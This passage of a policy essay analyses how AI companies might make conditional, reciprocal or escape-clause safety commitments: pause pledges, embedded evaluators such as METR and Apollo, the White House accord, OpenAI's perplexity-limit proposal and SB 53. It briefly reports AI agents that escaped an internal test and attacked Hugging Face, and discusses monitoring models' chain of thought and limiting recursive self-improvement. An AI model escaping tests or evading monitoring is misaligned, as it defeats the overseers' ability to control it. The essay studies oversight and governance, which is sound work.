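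But mutual racing at 2 each also qualifies, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. It also assumes that the players can't change their devices afterwards and that each device reads the other correctly, and neither is true of a chief executive's blog post.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to many countries, each of which commits to emissions cuts that depend on what the others do. It was modeled on a compact between American states, whose members will give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once they control a majority of all electors. A coordinator could treat AI companies' promises similarly by assuming at first that every company with a conditional promise pauses, then striking out any whose condition fails,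 and repeating until no more fail. With the original promises of A, B and C, the coordinator strikes out nobody and can announce a date for all three. If D is present and B will pause only if every other company does, the coordinator strikes out B in the first round, and A and C remain. This procedure finds the largest possible pause as long as no company promises to do less when others do more.

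Here, too, the commitments have to be binding, so AI companies would need a contract that competition law allows, or a statute. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four increasingly strict arrangements for AI developers who find dangerous capabilities in a model. The loosest relies on public pressure and the strictest on law. In the other two, developers could agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions, or one auditor could test everyone's models and all the developers would pause if any model failed. A shared auditor would solve the problem of each company waiting for the others to pause first, because a failed test would give them all the same reason to stop on the same day.

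### Small concessions instead of one large deal

In 1962, Charles Osgood proposed a way for the superpowers to reduce tension without a contract, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small concession, makes it on the promised date in a form the other side can check, and invites a response without demanding one. It keeps making concessions for a while even if the other side doesn't respond, but stays strong enough to defend itself. If the other side does respond, the first side offers a bigger concession.

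The best-known evidence dates from June 1963, when President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said the Soviet Union would stop making strategic bombers. Within two months, the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni presented the episode as support for gradual concessions in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). However, the two governments might have reached a treaty anyway, because they had been negotiating about tests since 1958 and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both only months before.

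In 1991 President Bush announced the withdrawal of most American short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev responded in kind about a week later. Gorbachev had made an offer of his own in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In laboratory games, which Svenn Lindskold reviewed in 1978, players who announced cooperative moves and then made them tended to get more cooperation back, though they could see each other's moves at once and had little at stake. This is fair evidence that announced concessions can start an exchange between parties that already want one, but weak evidence that they can change the mind of a rival that wants to win.

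### What executives and staff have offered

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop. Trazzi ended his strike without getting the statement. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so.

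Hassabis's condition is much harder to meet than Trazzi's, because it fails if even one government refuses. Amodei set a different condition at Davos, suggesting that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace of AI would be a matter between him and Hassabis. He was confident the two of them could work it out. Neither man gave a date or length for the pause, or a way to check it, and neither gave up anything by answering. Altman was vaguer still in July, when he told a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

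The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July and had 1,134 signatures that day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later it had 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not promise to slow down themselves, even conditionally.

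That request fits the theory, since a reciprocal promise means little until companies can check on each other. Endorsing it required almost nothing of the two companies, and outsiders had nothing to verify afterwards. But the letter did show that many people at Google and Meta wanted the option of a slowdown, whatever their managers thought.

### An offer of inspectors, and the reply

Amodei's essay of 12 September comes closest to Osgood's plan. He asked for a general slowdown, but he committed Anthropic to a smaller step it could take alone, admitting embedded evaluators. These outsiders work inside the company, check whether it follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei called admitting them the key step for verifying any later promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside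 banks. His offer did not depend on anyone's response, though he called on governments to require the same of other companies.

Altman replied that OpenAI would do it too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" but made no matching promise. He added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a finished model would not address the risk that worried Amodei most, which was that AI systems inside the companies would help build their successors faster.

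Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to keep its promise by giving employee-level access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as NDTV reported them in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with Apollo's at OpenAI, as thezvi described them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

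| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people |
| **Length** | Ongoing | Four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No internal Slack; restricted contact with staff |
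| **Publication** | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Redactions for confidentiality; OpenAI must attest to what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI's other arrangements are also narrow. Transluce gets six weeks to examine one set of alignment tests, with a longer visit planned for 2027. METR gets to examine a single large training run, although it had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave the evaluators.

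Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). In the same report, OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, recalled assessors haggling over small improvements in access and wondering why they had to, since Altman had already promised it publicly.

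According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord requires much less than Altman promised. OpenAI may mean to fulfil his promise later and regard these assessments as a start. But so far Altman has matched Amodei's announcement more closely than OpenAI has matched Anthropic's conduct. Part of the trouble is that neither man defined "employee-like access" in September. Osgood wanted concessions that the other side could check against the announcement, and a vague phrase makes that difficult.

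Anthropic's record on independent evaluation has gaps too. Reuters reported before the October announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic has since given METR good terms, but SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

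These evaluators are still the easiest to check of anything companies have delivered in this exchange. METR has committed to describing the limits of its access, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, so outsiders will learn roughly how much they are missing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. If companies ever agree to limit their training, someone will have to be inside the companies during training to check whether they comply.

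The companies have given up little by accepting outside evaluation. They spend staff time, lose some secrecy and risk embarrassing findings. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. None of this slows either company down, and both present outside evaluation partly as a way to avoid slowing down. That makes outside evaluation a sensible first concession, but it is weak evidence of restraint unless the evaluators can also stop a training run.

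### An accord without a condition

On 29 September, Google, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord created no new legal requirement, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

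Six companies signed the accord on the same day, but its text doesn't make any company's commitment conditional on the others keeping theirs. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as declaring themselves committed "regardless of whether this is required". If xAI ignored the accord, the other five would have no agreed right to do the same and no agreed way to respond. None of the six promised to slow down.

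It would also be hard to show that a signatory had ignored the accord. The signatories have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose an auditor and a test that suit it. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the public sees only what the company or the auditor publishes. For a company that already had internal controls, the added cost could be as small as one audit contract.

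Google, Meta and xAI seem to have made no public commitments beyond the accord. None of them appears to have promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mark Zuckerberg praised the accord because every major American laboratory had signed up to controls and audits, which suggests he cares whether rivals make the same commitments. The signatories also agreed to meet to establish safety standards. If they use those meetings to compare how quickly each is advancing, they could draft the kind of conditional promise that the accord lacks, though competition law may limit what they can agree on without government help.

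### A number to attach a limit to

Any promise to hold back at a certain level of capability needs a way to measure that level. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If its uncertainty equals that of a choice between ten equally likely tokens, its perplexity is 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 0.

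GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was in effect choosing between 2.7 tokens. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, and the company expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

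Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of what would be good enough is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. His proposal would combine a reciprocal commitment with an if-then commitment. But rivals have nothing specific to agree to yet, because Pachocki proposed no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

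A common ceiling would let other companies catch up with the leader, whereas a freeze would preserve its advantage. If the ceiling were 0.72, for example, the leader would reach it first and wait for the others. That should make the proposal more attractive to followers and a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI, if OpenAI is ahead on this measure.

The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki listed. Companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores can't be compared directly. Perplexity also describes only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little on OpenAI's graph, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit just below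 GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI wants to use the measure alongside others, and it would need to, because a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models by other means.

Outsiders can't easily check the figures because OpenAI took the test data from its own internal code and some of its models are unreleased. Microsoft did measure one of its base models on the same data and got 0.819, according to the Japanese edition of HeadTopics (2026). Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the effort but warned that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that no figures were available from any other laboratory. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

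The disclosure still gave rivals useful information about how fast OpenAI's pretraining is improving and where the company expects the next jump. OpenAI can't take that information back, which makes the disclosure a sunk cost in Quek's terms. It is only weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop at a limit, but a company that wanted only to win would have had some reason to keep the graph to itself.

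Eight days later, in its essay on keeping people in control, OpenAI set out the wider principle that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if the AI is perfectly obedient. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its models. OpenAI argued that the standards have to be shared because otherwise the more careful companies lose ground, and it gave its own pause in September as an example. It did not promise to stop at any threshold if the others refused to, but it wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. That statement does not depend on what rivals do, but it includes no test for whether control is at risk, so OpenAI would decide that itself.

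Anthropic has not adopted OpenAI's measure. In his own November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. The two companies therefore agree that everyone should accept limits, but propose different ones. If each waits for the other to accept its version, neither will pause and neither will have broken a promise, as in the case where A, B and C all keep going.

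### A safe thing to say

A cynic would say that a company risks little by promising to stop if everyone else does, because somebody will always refuse. The company gets credit for its good intentions and never has to act on them. The risk shrinks as the condition includes more parties, and "every company and country" is about as broad as a condition can be.

Some invented numbers show how far this objection reaches. Suppose a company that wants to race would gain 1 in goodwill by making the promise and lose 8 if the pause actually happened. It comes out ahead as long as the chance that everybody else joins is below one in eight. With four undecided rivals, each as likely to join as not, the chance is about 6 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.5 and the racer happily promises. If two of the four then commit themselves firmly, the chance rises to 25 per cent and the expected loss to 2. Now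 the racer would rather stay silent. The promise is cheap talk from the first company to make it and a real test for the last. (If a racer can break its word unnoticed, of course, it is cheap at every stage, which is why Amodei was right to start with the inspectors.)

Even an early promise has some use. Once its rivals have agreed to hold back, a company that said it would join them can no longer blame them for its own racing, and its staff can remind it of that. A government that wants a slowdown learns which companies it needs to persuade or compel. A refusal to promise is also informative, because a company that would not pause even if everyone else did must have a reason for racing other than its rivals' behaviour.

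Amodei's position on this is still unclear. He calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection would not apply if those states paused too, but he also points to the benefits of AI and believes it can be built safely. At Scott Alexander's request, thezvi asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he said yes, the question of who else had to join would remain, while rivals would learn from a no that Anthropic wants a slower race but would not agree to end it on any terms.

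## Safety policies that loosen when rivals do not match them

A company with an escape clause must hold back until a rival's conduct releases it, while one with a reciprocal commitment can keep racing until its rival holds back. This difference matters when a company can't tell what its rival is doing, because only the escape clause requires it to hold back in the meantime. It also matters when both companies make the same kind of promise. Two companies with escape clauses both start by holding back, and neither can race until the other does, but two with reciprocal commitments can keep racing while each waits for the other to hold back first. Otherwise, the two promises would have much the same effect.

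Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain an escape clause. Since February 2026 it has been closer to a reciprocal commitment.

### From a footnote to an appendix

Safety frameworks have had escape clauses from the start. METR developed the idea of these frameworks in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reproduces the clause that METR recommended at the time. Under it, a company could keep building stronger models if it believed that its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

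Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a much narrower exception. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor so reckless that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the policy's second version. By May 2025, under a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer posed a serious risk to the world and had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

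If there was no such rival and a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and removed the general duty to pause and the footnote. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct affects Anthropic's duties.

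In the first situation, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Reports that a pause depends on a significant lead are accurate for this situation but not for the second, in which Anthropic must delay even without a lead. In that situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must match those competitors' protections and delay until it does. In the third situation, a rival has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic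 promises a significant effort to match it, but not a delay.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. For future models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic previously needed grounds to loosen its rules, but now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty now favors going ahead. Karnofsky opposes making delay the default because companies know little about each other's safeguards and unreleased models, and Anthropic might have to make a damaging pause that nobody thought wise.

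Both duties to delay also depend on what "highly capable" means, and Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth. Anthropic specifies that it would not count as a doubling if automated research only kept progress steady when its pace would otherwise have halved. The company could therefore automate much of its research before the appendix required any delay.

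Anthropic can still pause when the appendix does not require it. The company added a sentence to that effect in April, explaining that readers had asked for more clarity. Anthropic would have been free to pause without that sentence, and rivals can't use it to hold the company to anything.

### What the other companies wrote

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a more conventional escape clause. It applies if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with dangerous capabilities at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger, as long as doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Confirmation would be easiest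 for a model that anyone can download and test, and much harder for one that a rival uses only internally.

Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. Google warns that some safeguards do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google does not specify what event would release it from its commitments, or commit to minimum safeguards that it would keep regardless of what others do.

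Meta's framework of February 2025 made its danger threshold depend on what rivals had released. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released a model that could do the same harm, Meta's model would no longer be unique, so on a natural reading the promise would not apply and Meta would have no exception to announce. In August 2025, xAI instead set numerical targets for its own models. One was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. xAI can change that target, but it does not depend on what rivals do.

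| Policy | What loosens the rules | Who decides | What the company must disclose | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2025** | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and endangers the world | The board, on a proposal from management | The overall risk, including its own share | No stated minimum |
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | No significant lead, and no proof that all relevant rivals are careful | Management; also the board and a trust if the comparison with rivals matters greatly | How rivals compare, how that affected the decision, the benefits, and its lobbying | Its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse |
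| **OpenAI, 2025** | A rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | Management, advised by an internal safety group | The adjustment, with evidence that OpenAI is still more protective | More protection than the rival has |
| **Google DeepMind, 2025** | Others do not adopt similar measures | Google | Nothing specific to this exception | No stated minimum |
| **Meta, 2025** | A rival's model already enables the same harm | Meta | Nothing specific to this exception | No stated minimum |

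Anthropic's current policy has the most demanding disclosure rules of the five. The trust in the table is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and admit when those risks are significant in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are riskier. But the policy requires the full comparison with competitors only if Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on that comparison to justify going ahead. The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to announce which situation it believes it is in.

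### Who has to slow down in a close race

The promise does not define "significant lead" in months, and delaying shrinks the lead on which the duty to delay depends. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, treats any lead over three months as significant, and needs six months to make its model safe. If the rival keeps working at the same speed, each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. After five months Anthropic is only three months ahead, so its duty ends with a month of safety work left. To finish the work before the duty ended, it would have needed a lead of at least nine months. The promise therefore requires a delay no longer than the difference between the lead and the minimum, however long the safety work takes.

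In a close race no company has a significant lead, so this part of the appendix delays no one. The assist clause doesn't cause a delay either, because it binds only a company that is behind. The table shows what would happen if one company had made both promises.

| The company's position | Anthropic's appendix | Assist clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Far ahead** | Delay until the model is safe or the lead shrinks | Nothing |
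| **Level with rivals that are all careful** | Match their safeguards, with a delay if necessary | Nothing |
| **Level with rivals, one of them careless** | No delay | Nothing |
| **Behind a careful rival that is close to AGI** | Match its safeguards, unless another rival at this level is careless | Stop competing and start assisting |
| **Behind a careless rival** | No delay | Nothing |

Neither promise covers a company that is level with a careless rival or behind one, which is when it has most reason to fear what the rival will build, and so to hurry. The word "all" in Anthropic's second condition means that one careless developer that has a highly capable model, or soon will, is enough to release Anthropic. A promise to pause only if every other company does has the same weakness.

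Anthropic could cover part of the gap by promising to match the median competitor, or to delay for a fixed number of weeks even in a close race. With either promise, it would lose some ground to the careless company. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding additions that need no information about rivals, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

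### The case for an honest exception

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy mainly because of a collective action problem. In its view, if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen, and kept that sentence in July.

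Karnofsky's defence rests more on how the old policy worked inside the company. He credits it above all with strengthening protection against people who try to trick Anthropic's models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That goal was ambitious but achievable, and putting it in the policy got many busy teams to work on it. The next thresholds, however, would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing the company almost as much.

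Karnofsky says this created enormous pressure to find that models were still below the thresholds. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but its models were evidently getting close to one threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold. Had a model reached it, Anthropic would have needed a written case about the risks of misaligned models and a level of security it already claimed to have, but it would not necessarily have had to pause. The timing fits Karnofsky's account of a policy under strain, but it also fits a less flattering one, in which the company removed the threshold because its models were approaching it.

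A company may also be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer argue that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in such circumstances would seem to be raising a false alarm, while rivals used the pause to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leading company can most credibly propose a general slowdown, so falling behind could make a slowdown less likely.

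These are good reasons to avoid a long, unconditional pause, but Karnofsky disagrees with his own company's account on one important point. Anthropic calls the race a collective action problem, while he doesn't see it as a coordination problem or think the Prisoner's Dilemma fits. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If they would race whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals can't make them careful. He seems to accept this, describing the appendix as a signal of intentions with fairly small benefits and downsides.

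Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and obeyed it, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They also think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. But the new rule also lets Anthropic justify going ahead by comparing itself with rivals, so the temptation they describe remains, though more people now have to approve the argument and the company has to publish it.

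### When every exception justifies another

Critics fear that when one company makes an exception to its safety policy, others will use it to justify doing the same. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards and raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 5 per cent. Four other developers could each save money by dropping their own safeguards, and each would add 1 percentage point. Each could correctly say that its own addition is small compared with the existing 5 per cent, but if all four drop their safeguards, the risk nearly doubles to 9 per cent.

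OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the company that triggered the clause, so OpenAI can't start a contest to have the fewest safeguards. But it compares itself only with that company. If four developers have strong safeguards and a fifth has almost none, OpenAI may in principle weaken its own nearly to the fifth's level, as long as the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. A company that compared itself with the average would have much less room to loosen its safeguards. OpenAI could also limit the damage by taking into account what would happen if every rival used the same argument.

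Williams and Freund worry that the many developers who modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might now drop their own promises to pause without adopting the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. Karnofsky hopes that others will copy Anthropic's whole policy, and thinks little would be lost if they admitted they would not pause. He does not believe that any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

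Other critics object to how Anthropic presented its old promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he replied that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, and that his own writing on such policies had generally discussed escape clauses. The written record does contain an exception, but it was a footnote about careless rivals, which gave readers little warning that the company might remove the main rule before any rival had triggered the exception.

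Anthropic replaced its policy before the escape clause in the footnote applied. Using the clause would have required the company to acknowledge a serious risk and lobby for regulation. To a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next promise, this order of events probably matters more than the clause itself. Karnofsky considered waiting until the clause applied, but he feared that using it would teach other developers that they could scrap commitments as soon as these became inconvenient, with no public alarm, a lesson they could also have learned from the replacement.

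No company appears to have publicly invoked a clause of this kind. That is only weak evidence that companies are keeping their safeguards up, because they can get around a rule without mentioning a careless rival. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI intended to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, since it had not yet written the safeguards for such models. OpenAI then designated its Astra model as critical in cyberattack capability before updating the framework. In August it announced new safeguards, promised to revise the framework and slowed some training, but it restarted its largest training run at the end of the month.

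To decide between the defenders and the critics, outsiders would need to know why companies changed their safeguards. The critics' case would be much stronger if several developers weakened protections already in use and cited Anthropic's rewrite, or each other's, as the reason. Shorter policy documents alone would be weak evidence. The defenders argue that removing the automatic pause makes it easier for Anthropic to admit that its own models are dangerous, so a risk report in which Anthropic did so would support their case. They also predict that a company that pauses alone will lose customers and staff without slowing anyone else, which outsiders can check when a company pauses.

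OpenAI published a second, narrower framework in May 2026, three months after Anthropic's rewrite. It may have been imitating Anthropic, but a new law gave it a separate reason to publish.

### What happens when a promise has legal force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is managing those risks or following its framework.

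A million dollars is a small sum for these companies, though a court case would also bring bad publicity and force them to explain internal decisions. Before SB 53, a company that broke its own framework risked mainly embarrassment. Now the law constrains it a little, which should make its promises more believable. But the company still decides how much to promise, and a careful lawyer will advise it to promise only what it is sure to do.

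OpenAI's May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework is meant to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate policy. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of it and lists four differences.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, according to the critics |
|---|---|---|
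| **Models with critical capabilities** | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
| **Outside testing** | Work with third parties when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| **Internal safety group** | Assess threats, thresholds and safeguards | No such assignment |
| **Models used only inside OpenAI** | Covered | Largely left out |

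The comparison makes the older framework look somewhat firmer than it is. OpenAI controls when its promised halt to development would end, because it writes the safeguards. It promises outside testing only when it judges the testing warranted and feasible. The last difference may be the most serious, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so OpenAI could not lawfully leave those risks out altogether.

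Not For Private Gain argues that the narrower document casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to everything the document omits. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI wanted a legal minimum alongside a more ambitious voluntary policy that prosecutors couldn't enforce. It had some reason for caution, because critics had already claimed that its February release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety laws. Either way, the document from May shows rivals which commitments OpenAI can't easily abandon.

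Anthropic has made the same separation. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its promises about competitors, as voluntary. If Anthropic had a significant lead and failed to delay as promised, then to act against it, California would probably have to show that it had misled the public or that the compliance framework contained a similar duty.

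SB 53 also makes escape clauses more useful to the companies that write them. If a company puts one in the framework the law requires and later lowers its safeguards as the clause allows, it has still complied, so the clause gives it a defence in court as well as an explanation to the public. A legislature could prevent this by setting minimum safeguards, which would also bind careless rivals and remove much of the reason for an exception. California instead requires each developer to describe its own approach and lets it change that approach at any time. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons, so it can lawfully drop a promise shortly before the promise would have required it to stop.

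## The claim of a "race to the top"

Companies write escape clauses because they fear that a careless rival will force everyone to lower their standards. Anthropic has long argued that a careful company can also raise standards, because if one leading company adopts a stricter safety practice, its rivals will come under pressure to adopt something similar. Amodei calls this the "race to the top".

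Amodei told Time, in *Inside Anthropic*, that the way Anthropic competes in the market could start a race to the top. He most recently made the argument in October 2026, in a long reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints. He wrote that by showing how to build the technology responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry", and that the effect is much stronger if the company setting the example is at the frontier.

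Setting an example for rivals is different from reassuring them. A promise to hold back works only if rivals believe it, but they can copy Anthropic's safety practices even if they think Amodei is a hypocrite. The two aims can also conflict, because a company that builds the strongest models it can so that others will follow its example on safety also gives them more reason to fear being overtaken.

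As a case for building a company like Anthropic, the argument needs five premises:

1. A safety-minded company has to be at the frontier to influence the others.
2. It adopts a safety practice that costs it something.
3. Customers, staff, regulators or the fear of embarrassment push rivals to copy the practice.
4. The copies have real content.
5. The gain outweighs the harm of adding another strong competitor to the race.

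### Whether influence requires a frontier model

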